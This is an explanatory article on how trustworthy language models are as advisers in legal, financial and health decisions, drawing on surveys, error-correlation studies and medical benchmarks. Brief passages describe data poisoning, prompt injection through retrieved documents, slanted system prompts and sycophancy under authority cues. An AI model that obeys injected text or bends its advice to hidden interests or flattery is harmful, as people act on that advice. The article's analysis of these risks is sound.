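# Trustworthiness of language models as advisers in legal, financial and health-care decisions

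## What it means to rely on a language model for advice

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor, a solicitor or a financial adviser. A model's trustworthiness as an adviser depends on how often its advice is right when nobody interferes, and on how easily somebody can manipulate it. Both matter because people act on the advice, sometimes in ways they cannot undo.

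### Three requests

Suppose someone with a bad headache asks a model whether to go to hospital. According to the NHS's *Headaches* guidance for British patients, most headaches go away on their own, and water, rest and paracetamol are enough. But the NHS advises emergency care if the headache started suddenly and is extremely painful, if it comes with a stiff neck or a very high temperature, or if the person had a head injury in the last three months. Someone who follows a model's advice to "rest and see how you feel tomorrow" spends the night at home, and if the cause is a bleed in the brain, they go without treatment during the hours when it would have mattered.

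A tenant in England receives a section 8 notice, the form with which a landlord starts an eviction, and asks whether they must leave by the date on it. They do not have to. According to the housing charity Shelter's *Section 8 court hearings* guide, the landlord has to give a valid notice, then get a possession order from a court, then send bailiffs. Newham Council's *Receiving a Section 8 Notice* advises tenants not to move until they have somewhere secure to go. A tenant who leaves early gives up the home and may also lose help from the council. According to the disability charity Scope's *Being evicted*, which predates the tenancy reform of May 2026, the council does not have to find short-term housing for a tenant who left before the court order.

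A worker with a defined benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life, asks whether to transfer it into a pot of money to invest. The transfer cannot be reversed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2020), which regulates British finance, and The Pensions Regulator believe that most people are best off keeping their defined benefit pension. The FCA's *Advice checker* explains that after a transfer, the employer and trustees are no longer responsible for the income, and the saver or an adviser has to make the pot last.

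Reliance here means acting on advice without fully checking it oneself. It can be complete, as when the person with the headache goes to bed, or partial, as when the tenant treats the answer as one opinion and then rings Shelter. In the pension case, English law limits reliance by requiring the saver to take advice from a regulated adviser above £30,000, according to the FCA's *Pension transfer advice*. The model can still influence whether the saver pursues a transfer and how they interpret what the adviser says.

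### How an answer comes about

If the saver types the pension question into a chatbot on a financial company's website, five things shape the reply, and somebody could slant it through any of them.

1. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This leaves a great deal of information about the world in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Errors in the text can come back out as errors in the advice, and anything that changed after the collection ended is missing. If a landlord gave notice before 1 May 2026, for instance, Shelter puts the deadline for going to court at 31 July 2026, which a model trained on older housing guides could easily get wrong. Planting false or slanted material in the collection goes by the name of data poisoning.

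2. The developer then trains the model further, towards answers that human or automated graders prefer. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, and it also rewards whatever the graders happen to like. If they like agreement, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the person asking even when that person is wrong. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe models' pursuit of accuracy as largely instrumental, a way of meeting the demands of a reward signal.

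3. The operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model, writes a system prompt. These are instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. On the pension website they might contain a line about tone, or a line about favouring the company's own funds.

4. Many products then fetch documents or web pages for the model to read before it answers, which is called retrieval. It can repair stale knowledge, since a fetched copy of Shelter's guide would supply the July deadline. It also lets strangers write into the model's input. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it instead of serving its user.

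5. Last comes the user's own message. A person who forgets to mention a fall six weeks ago gets advice for a headache without a head injury. Stray remarks count too. In the tests reported in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), which included medical and legal exam questions, models' accuracy shifted more the more senior the person said to endorse an answer. When a senior expert endorsed a wrong answer, models switched to it more often and became more confident in the error.

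The model receives the system prompt, the documents and the message as one stretch of text and extends it piece by piece. Markers in the text show who wrote each part, but the model learns to follow them through training and does so imperfectly.

### What a human adviser offers besides knowledge

A solicitor's client usually cannot judge the solicitor's knowledge of law either. Relying on the solicitor is reasonable partly because of the safeguards around the adviser.

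A human adviser holds a licence, which means that somebody has examined them and can take away their right to practise. In the UK, a saver can look up a pension adviser in the Financial Conduct Authority's public register before paying them. The adviser often has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. Confidentiality improves the advice, because patients are more likely to mention their drinking if they know that the doctor will keep it private. Clients can also sue, which gives the adviser a reason to take care and the client some hope of compensation.

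Marchal and colleagues make the same point about experts in general, whose credibility depends partly on peer review, incentives that reward truthfulness and penalties for intellectual dishonesty. A language model has no licence and no duties, though the companies behind it may have some, depending on liability rules that differ by country. A company's privacy policy may promise discretion with data, but that falls short of a professional's duty to a client. Plenty of human advice also lacks these protections, and people still listen to it, as when a relative with no licence or insurance gives firm views on pensions.

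### Trust, trustworthiness and manipulation

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust from reliance, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects good of them, while reliance is something a person does. A tenant with a court hearing in the morning may act on a chatbot's answer despite trusting it very little, because there is nobody else to ask that night.

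Trustworthiness is a property of the adviser, and surveys of how users feel cannot measure it. Marchal and colleagues would look for demonstrated competence, reasoning that others can test and refute, and honest habits such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge. People who trust an adviser more than it deserves usually over-rely on it, which means following its advice when it is wrong, especially when their own first judgement was right. Under-reliance is also harmful, as when a person ignores a correct instruction to go to hospital.

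Bad advice can come from error or from manipulation. Error is an unprompted mistake, including a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case). Manipulation means causing a model to give advice that serves someone's aim, or follows irrelevant pressure, at the expense of the person advised. A tenant who reads "you must leave by the 14th" cannot tell from the sentence whether the model mixed up old and new rules or a letting agency put that line into the system prompt.

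This difference matters a great deal when measuring trustworthiness. Testing a model on a sample of ordinary questions gives a fair estimate of its ordinary error rate. But manipulation occurs where somebody gains by it, so a model that answers 95 out of 100 pension questions correctly in a test might answer most of them badly on a website whose owner earns commission on pension transfers. Irrelevant pressure can also change the advice when nobody wants it to be wrong, for example, if the model drops a correct answer because the user mentions a cousin who is a lawyer.

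### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson doesn't know enough about the field to check the experts' answers directly. The philosopher John Hardwig had called laypeople's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman thought that a layperson could sometimes do better, and he listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, interests and biases, and track record. A person using a chatbot more often has one adviser and is deciding whether to rely on it at all, but the same five kinds of evidence would apply.

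#### Arguments

Goldman distinguishes two ways a layperson can use an expert's argument. The first is to become justified in believing the premises and see that they support the conclusion. This is hard because many premises are "esoteric", meaning that judging them takes expertise. The second is to watch how the experts argue with each other. An expert who always has a rebuttal probably knows more than one who never does. But Goldman warns against reading much into quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can also display.

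A language model can supply endless arguments on request, nearly all of them smoothly written, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users can mistake stylistic polish for reliability. A further difficulty, which Goldman did not have to consider, is that a model's account of its reasoning can be a plausible story for an answer already fixed. Marchal and colleagues note this of current reasoning traces. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of a good process. The useful part of an explanation is whatever the user can check. If the model cites Shelter's three steps, the tenant can read them in Shelter's guide. The tenant then relies less on the model, but has not shown that relying on it was justified.

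#### Agreement

Asking a second chatbot is the obvious next move, and Goldman's treatment of agreement shows what it is worth. Suppose adviser X asserts some claim and adviser Y then asserts it too. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y asserts it, given that X does and it is true) > P(Y asserts it, given that X does and it is false).

Y's agreement with X is evidence that X is right only if Y reached the belief in a partly independent way that might have caught a mistake by X. A disciple who repeats a guru whether the guru is right or wrong adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand such disciples. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y agrees only 40% of the time.

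Different models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data, similar later training and similar architecture as possible causes. Training data and later training shape every answer a model gives, so there is a plausible reason to suspect that models that agree are not independent sources.

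*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine language models provides. The models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.39, so the standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People's judgments are not independent either, and Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human panels, treating annotators as interchangeable.

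A second model's agreement is weaker evidence when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a user might ask two models a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. If each model is right 80% of the time, one model's answer leaves the user 80% sure. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, and agreement would raise the user's confidence to 94%. With errors correlated at 0.39, both are wrong on about 10% of questions, and agreement raises it to only 87%.

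Consulting models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two open-weight models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two models.

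Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including the strongest of mid-2026, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Models' confidence does not necessarily reveal when they are all wrong. In a small exploratory comparison on science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports high confidence from two companies' models on the wrong answers they shared.

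None of these tests used real requests for advice, so the exact figures will not carry over to questions about, for example, an eviction notice. But disagreement between models looks like a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of items when its models were unanimous and on 63% when any model disagreed. A user who gets two different answers about a headache therefore has a reason to ask a human.

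#### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because an examiner certifies people who have mastered what the examiner takes to be the field's methods and facts. Models have exam scores and outside evaluations but no licence from a regulator. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence in each domain before wide deployment. Passing a professional exam would be weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. An exam samples a few hundred questions, and people who rely on the result assume that whoever answers them can also take a history from a frightened patient. Years of supervised practice support that assumption for doctors, but somebody still has to test it for models.

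#### Interests and biases

Goldman observes that information about an expert's interests is often among the easier kinds of evidence for a layperson to get, and that it can be revealing. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Such information is hard to get for a chatbot. The developer, the operator and any advertiser have financial interests, and the system prompt through which an operator could act on its interests is normally hidden. Information about training is also limited. In the GPT-4 era, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that outsiders did not know everything that went into some of the most popular models. Goldman also worried about a bias shared by a whole discipline, since consulting more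 of its members will not expose it. Similar training across companies could likewise give their models a shared bias that comparing their answers would not expose.

#### Track record

Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the layperson's best source of evidence. He gives the example of an eclipse, which only an astronomer can predict a century ahead but anyone can check on the day. A run of correct predictions is hard to explain by luck. Track record is probably the strongest of the five sources for language models too, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, and no solicitor has ever been tested on that scale. However, the record applies only to a particular version under particular instructions, and a developer can replace that version overnight. Tests in which nobody tried to manipulate the answers are also poor evidence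 of what happens when somebody does.

The user's own experience is much weaker evidence than such tests. The pension saver may wait twenty years to find out whether the advice was good. The headache sufferer finds out by morning, but most headaches go away anyway. An adviser that always answered "rest" would therefore have an almost spotless record among its users until one of them had meningitis. Goldman's description of a successful repair includes the necessary condition that the system return to working order "faster than untreated systems do".

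## What the advice should be compared with

A model's error rate means little unless it is compared with what the person would otherwise have relied on, which could be a professional, a web search, a friend or nothing. Advice that is wrong one time in twelve would be a poor substitute for a good solicitor's, but quite possibly better than a friend's guess. People who disagree about relying on models often seem to be comparing them with different alternatives.

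### The access argument

The strongest argument for relying on language models is that few people have a professional to turn to. Regulated financial advice reaches only around 9% of UK adults, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that legal aid mostly does not cover the legal problems people most often take to chatbots, such as deposits, dismissals and faulty goods. In the US, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 19% of people who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason.

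People who can't afford a professional would otherwise use a search engine, guess or leave the problem alone. A model can help them without matching a solicitor, as long as it is better than those alternatives. Telling them to consult a professional leaves them with the same options.

How far this argument applies depends on who the users are. The 9% figure doesn't mean that the other 91% want an adviser and can't get one. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, 42% said a main reason they didn't use AI with their money was that they could manage without outside help. The people who ask chatbots may also not be the ones who lack an adviser.

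### Who asks, and why

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults by the polling organisation Pew. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason. The most common reason was getting information quickly (28% of all adults), followed by working out what is causing symptoms (25%). In addition, 22% cited low cost, and 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor.

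Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, against 28% of lower-income adults, although the access argument might suggest the reverse. Poorer users, however, are much more likely to use AI because they can't afford a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025, covers people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Of those earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. The access argument therefore describes only a minority of users accurately.

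For law, the best evidence comes from a UK survey of 3,287 people, which the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, ran between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among 55- to 64-year-olds. Seventy-seven users shared their conversations, in which they asked about their rights and about what happens in court. Many wanted a letter drafted or improved, and some wanted reassurance as much as information. One asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff.

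The figure usually cited for finance is that 28 million UK adults take financial advice from AI. It comes from Lloyds Banking Group's Consumer Digital Index. FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech* reports the bank's finding that 56% of adults, about 28.8 million people, said they had used AI in the past 12 months to help manage their money. That includes budgeting and general financial education, so someone who once asked what a tax-free savings account is could count. Others changed the wording when they repeated the finding. Raconteur called it "financial guidance", and the headline of *Half of UK adults now use AI for financial advice, study finds* goes further by calling it advice.

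The FCA's survey found a much lower number, with 16% of consumers currently using AI for at least one personal finance task. That is about 8 million people, using the adult population implied by the Lloyds figures. Much of the gap is probably due to the questions, since Lloyds counted any help over a year and the FCA asked about current use for particular tasks. The method of contact probably doesn't explain the gap. Lloyds surveyed people online, by phone and in person, according to Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money*, while the FCA used an online panel, which would probably include more AI users, if anything.

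Of the FCA's 16%, 61% asked AI to suggest what they should do. About 10% of consumers therefore ask AI for something like advice, which is far below 56% but about the same as the share who receive regulated advice.

### One error rate against four comparators

Suppose that 1,000 people have a bad headache and 20 of them need emergency care. A model misses 5 of the 20 and sends 75 of the others to hospital unnecessarily, so it is wrong for 80 people, an error rate of 8%. All the figures here are invented to show how the comparison works.

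| What the person does | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital trips | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a specialist | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Sees a generalist | 4 | 56 | 6% |
| Follows the model | 5 | 75 | 8% |
| Searches the web | 8 | 142 | 15% |
| Does nothing | 20 | 0 | 2% |

Someone who could have seen a specialist does clearly worse with the model. The model is slightly worse than a generalist, but a person who values getting an answer at two in the morning might reasonably accept the difference. It is better than a web search on both counts.

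Doing nothing has the lowest error rate in the table but misses every emergency. For every 1,000 people who would otherwise have stayed in bed, the advice leads to 15 caught emergencies and 75 wasted trips. That is a good trade if a missed emergency is more than five times as bad as a wasted trip, and most people would say it is. A comparison with doing nothing therefore has to weigh harms as well as count errors. The medical benchmark NOHARM includes a do-nothing reference.

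People's real alternatives don't fit neatly into the rows of a table, partly because they depend on when help is available. If someone has a headache tonight and the specialist has a six-week waiting list, the advice should be compared with doing nothing. West Health found that 42% of recent users wanted help outside normal business hours, and many of them presumably had a doctor they could see on Monday.

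A web search is also no longer fully separate from a model. KFF points out that many search engines now put AI-generated summaries among their results, so a person who avoids chatbots may read a model's answer anyway. People may also treat the two sources differently. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those users followed the advice and 19% cross-checked it, and both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Following less advice limits the damage from a wrong answer, but checking less makes the error harder to catch, so it's hard to say which source is safer. The finding is tentative because it rests on only 63 users and chatbots have changed a lot since the survey.

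Some people use a chatbot along with other sources of help. JUSTICE found that chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for other people with a legal problem. For people who combine sources, the useful comparison is between their other sources with the chatbot and the same sources without it, which a test of the model on its own cannot provide.

### The patient, the professional and the regulator

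A patient needs to know whether using the model is better than their other options for the symptom they have now, and the answer can change from one night to the next.

A family doctor or a solicitor already knows the field and can check much of what a model produces. Their work with the model should therefore be compared with their work without it, counting the time spent checking. Comparing the model's error rate with the doctor's is not enough, because a model that makes more mistakes could still help if it makes them on different patients, and one that makes fewer could still do harm if the doctor stops checking its answers.

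A regulator's decision affects everyone, including people who never use a chatbot. A patient who can't reach a doctor at night may be right to ask a model, while a regulator may be right to stop a hospital replacing its night staff with the same model. The regulator also has to compare policies with each other, and probably none of them would lead to a world without chatbots. The UK government's plan notes that consumers already ask general-purpose tools about saving and investing but can't get equivalent features from their own banks, which face strict obligations and liability. If the FCA made it easier for banks to offer AI advice, the fair comparison would be with the unregulated advice their customers get today. The plan recommends that the FCA review the effects on consumers and competition before the government decides what to regulate.

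### Whether cheap advice displaces better help

The access argument depends on the model advising people who would otherwise get no advice. Critics reply that a free, instant answer also attracts people who would have paid for a better one or waited for it. There is some evidence of this in West Health's survey, where 14% of recent users had skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of what AI told them. West Health puts the number at roughly 14 million Americans, although 14% of the 66 million users it reports would be about 9 million.

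In JUSTICE's survey, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of people who had not used a chatbot. If chatbot use caused the whole gap, about 25 of the 233 users would otherwise have sought a solicitor's advice. But people could easily have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor or because the dispute was too small to need one. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

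The usual reply is that most people use the model alongside other help. Only 6% of JUSTICE's users relied on the chatbot alone, and users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. In West Health's survey, 84% of recent users still saw a provider, and 46% said AI had made them more confident in talking to one. Some of the appointments people skip would have been unnecessary, though patients are badly placed to know which.

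This reply seems right about present users, but it also weakens the access argument. If 84% of recent users saw a provider anyway, then for most of them the model should not be compared with having no advice at all. The harm from displacement also depends on how good the model is. On the invented figures above, 1,000 people who use the model instead of a generalist have one more missed emergency among them, while 1,000 who would otherwise have done nothing have 15 fewer. Displacement could then be common and there could still be fewer missed emergencies overall. This would not be true of a much worse model, and even a good one would harm some people while helping others.

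Chatbots may also take up human advisers' time. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of advice services struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents that people bring them. Quarterly county court claims in England and Wales rose by 30%, from 319,242 at the end of 2022 to 415,807 at the end of 2025. JUSTICE cautions that this is only a correlation, and that the recovery from Covid could be part of it. If AI-drafted claims do contribute, they also lengthen waits for people who have never used a chatbot.

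### Whether those with the fewest alternatives can spot errors

The access argument is about people with nobody else to ask. A tenant in that position probably won't notice a wrong answer about notice periods that a solicitor would probably catch. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, by the research organisation NORC, reports slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. The FCA found that 46% of financially vulnerable consumers would use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations, compared with 36% of all consumers.

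Some people are also mistaken about what protects them. When the FCA asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong, 21% of consumers chose at least one form of redress that does not exist. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% did. JUSTICE says that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers. If so, chatbots would make more errors for the people wider access to advice is meant to help.

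Defenders of chatbots can answer that a tenant who can't spot a mistake in a chatbot's answer can't spot one on a web forum or in a solicitor's letter either. A chatbot can sometimes help with this. One person in the JUSTICE survey pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language", and others used chatbots to check whether their solicitor's conduct was normal. The defence is fair when chatbots are compared with web searches, but weaker when they are compared with a helpline, where a trained person can notice that the caller has left something out.

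The most excluded people may not use chatbots, and so may be neither helped nor harmed by them. JUSTICE's chatbot users were younger than other people with legal problems, and more likely to be male and in work. Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, concludes that AI is "not the solution" for the most marginalised, and asks how to provide reliable AI advice to some people while targeting in-person help at those who need it most.

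### Whether one fault reaches millions

Bad human advisers harm a few clients at a time. About 17 million adults, six in ten of the people in the Lloyds figure, use ChatGPT, and a mistake it makes about a pension rule could reach all of them who ask about that rule.

Language models may do no more harm on average than human advisers, but one model's error can affect many people at once. Suppose a million people ask the same question and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the number of people who get bad advice will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000. If everyone uses the same model, and it has a 1% chance of being wrong on that question, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all million do. The expected number is 10,000 either way, but courts and ombudsmen can deal with a steady flow of 10,000 cases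 much more easily than with a million at once.

A shared fault is also easier to find and repair. Testers can examine one model on behalf of everyone who uses it, and its developer can correct it for all of them in a day, which nobody can do for thousands of separate advisers. The UK government's plan proposes measures along these lines for financial firms, which depend on a small number of AI and cloud companies: a shared record of AI incidents and near misses, independent assurance of the models that firms buy, and faster work on bringing critical suppliers under regulators' oversight. The plan also favours more diverse suppliers, but Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models make overlapping errors, which suggests that this would help less than it might seem. Correcting a model also doesn't help people who have already acted on its faulty advice, for example by transferring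 a pension.

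## How good the advice is in health care

Medical advice can do harm by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something the patient needs. Exam questions with one right answer are a poor test for omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts both kinds of error and estimates the harm of doing nothing. The benchmark's mid-2026 version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that retrieve information from medical articles or guidelines.

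### How NOHARM measures harm

The benchmark starts from 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, based on messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists about real patients. Physicians changed the details so that nobody could identify the patients, and specialists approved each case. The specialists also chose ten variations on each case, 1,000 in all, that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

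Eight language models then suggested things a doctor might do in each case, sensible or not. After merging similar suggestions, the researchers had 4,249 different actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A doctor should take an action rated 7 or more, so leaving it out is an error. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is also an error. For ratings in between, neither choice is an error. Errors are worse the further the rating is from 5. Leaving out a 9 or recommending a 1 is a severe error, but only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

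In one case, a doctor asks whether a patient with advanced melanoma can continue her cancer drug after a serious reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the automated grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medication. Wu and colleagues use this as their example of a weaker answer.

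Depending on the system, following the advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, those with at least one step that all three physicians thought it would be severely harmful to skip. Compared with doing nothing, the rate was about a third lower for the worst model and more than nine-tenths lower for the best system. The four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them.

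Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that the rate of potentially severely harmful answers from general-purpose models ranges from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. They conclude that even the best model gives such an answer almost one time in ten. The problems tested had already puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist, so the finding is less alarming than it would be if it applied to everything people ask. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a measure of how often harm happens in real life.

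Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are hard to catch by checking the answer because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a trusted answer looks the same whether or not it is complete. For example, a patient wouldn't know to look up a blood test that the model never mentions.

Some of these omissions may be due to the grading. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was very strict, and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, which a model, or a generalist doctor, might not treat as part of the question. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high. The models should still have an advantage over doing nothing, and it may be understated, because strict grading lowers a model's score for steps it only implied but doesn't lower the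 score for doing nothing.

However, every model did worse on the variants, which changed irrelevant details of the case. The clinical tools declined less than the general ones. Two patients with the same problem could therefore get advice of different quality because their doctors described it differently.

### Physicians with and without a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with ordinary resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The researchers graded the 606 plans in the same way as the models' answers, using a score called F1:

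F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both measures weight items by severity, with a severe item counting three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one. A plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores only 0.64, so a short plan can lose a lot of marks even if nearly everything in it is right.

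Physicians scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. The transcripts suggest this was because physicians who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's own answers in those chats, so the physicians were contributing things that the model had missed.

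Doctors who actually used AI did much better than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because more skilled doctors may have been more willing to use AI, or may have used it on different cases.

This is good evidence that a model can help a generalist with a hard case, but weaker evidence that a patient should prefer the model to the generalist, because the physicians were writing about strangers they could not examine or question. The scoring system also rewards completeness, which probably suits a model better than a busy doctor.

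Models could also improve each other's answers, as long as a strong model did the final review. Having a model review another model's answer beat having it review its own by 2.6 percentage points on average. This fits the evidence that models' errors overlap heavily but not completely.

### Questions that patients ask

Patients' questions are usually much shorter than a doctor's referral. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 patient questions to four chatbots in late 2024, including "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians judged whether each answer was as good as a specialist's written reply, without knowing which chatbot had written it. Depending on the chatbot, they found 21.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 43.2% (Llama) of the answers problematic, and 5% to about 13% unsafe.

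The most common fault was not asking for more information. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o assumed the object was a penny, although a button battery would need urgent removal. Several answers recommended water for constipated or congested children without saying that it can be fatal for young infants. The question itself often caused the problem, but a doctor would have asked the child's age. Only one physician judged each answer, so other physicians might disagree with some of the judgments. The models tested are also now old.

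Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested newer models in July 2026. They typed 150 questions about breathing problems into the ordinary web versions of three chatbots, asking each question twice. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Among other things, they checked triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the person needs.

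| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

There were only 50 high-risk questions, so ChatGPT's 8% represents four answers. The researchers also chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, though a typical user would presumably ask fewer high-risk ones. Even so, these are free-text answers from products people use, and all three chatbots sometimes told a person who needed an ambulance or an emergency department to do something slower. The results can't show how much chatbots have improved since 2024, because Draelos and colleagues used different questions and standards.

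### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began within days of the launch. It used 60 short case descriptions based on 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms only and once with findings such as blood tests added. Each description had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

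The finding that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health listed a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could speak in full sentences.

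Ramaswamy and colleagues later tried four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and the system missed none in 128 answers. Pooling all the emergencies would bring the miss rate down to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. One reviewer added in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the 16 versions are not really separate tests if changing a patient's race or sex hardly affects the answer.

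A relative's remark playing down the symptoms had a significant effect on the chatbot's answers only in borderline cases, where physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable. In those cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with such remarks. The reported odds ratio is 11.7, whereas the raw percentages give about 4.5, probably because the statistical model allows for repeated use of the same vignettes. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the answers given after such a remark stayed within the acceptable range, so the remarks rarely led to clearly unsafe advice.

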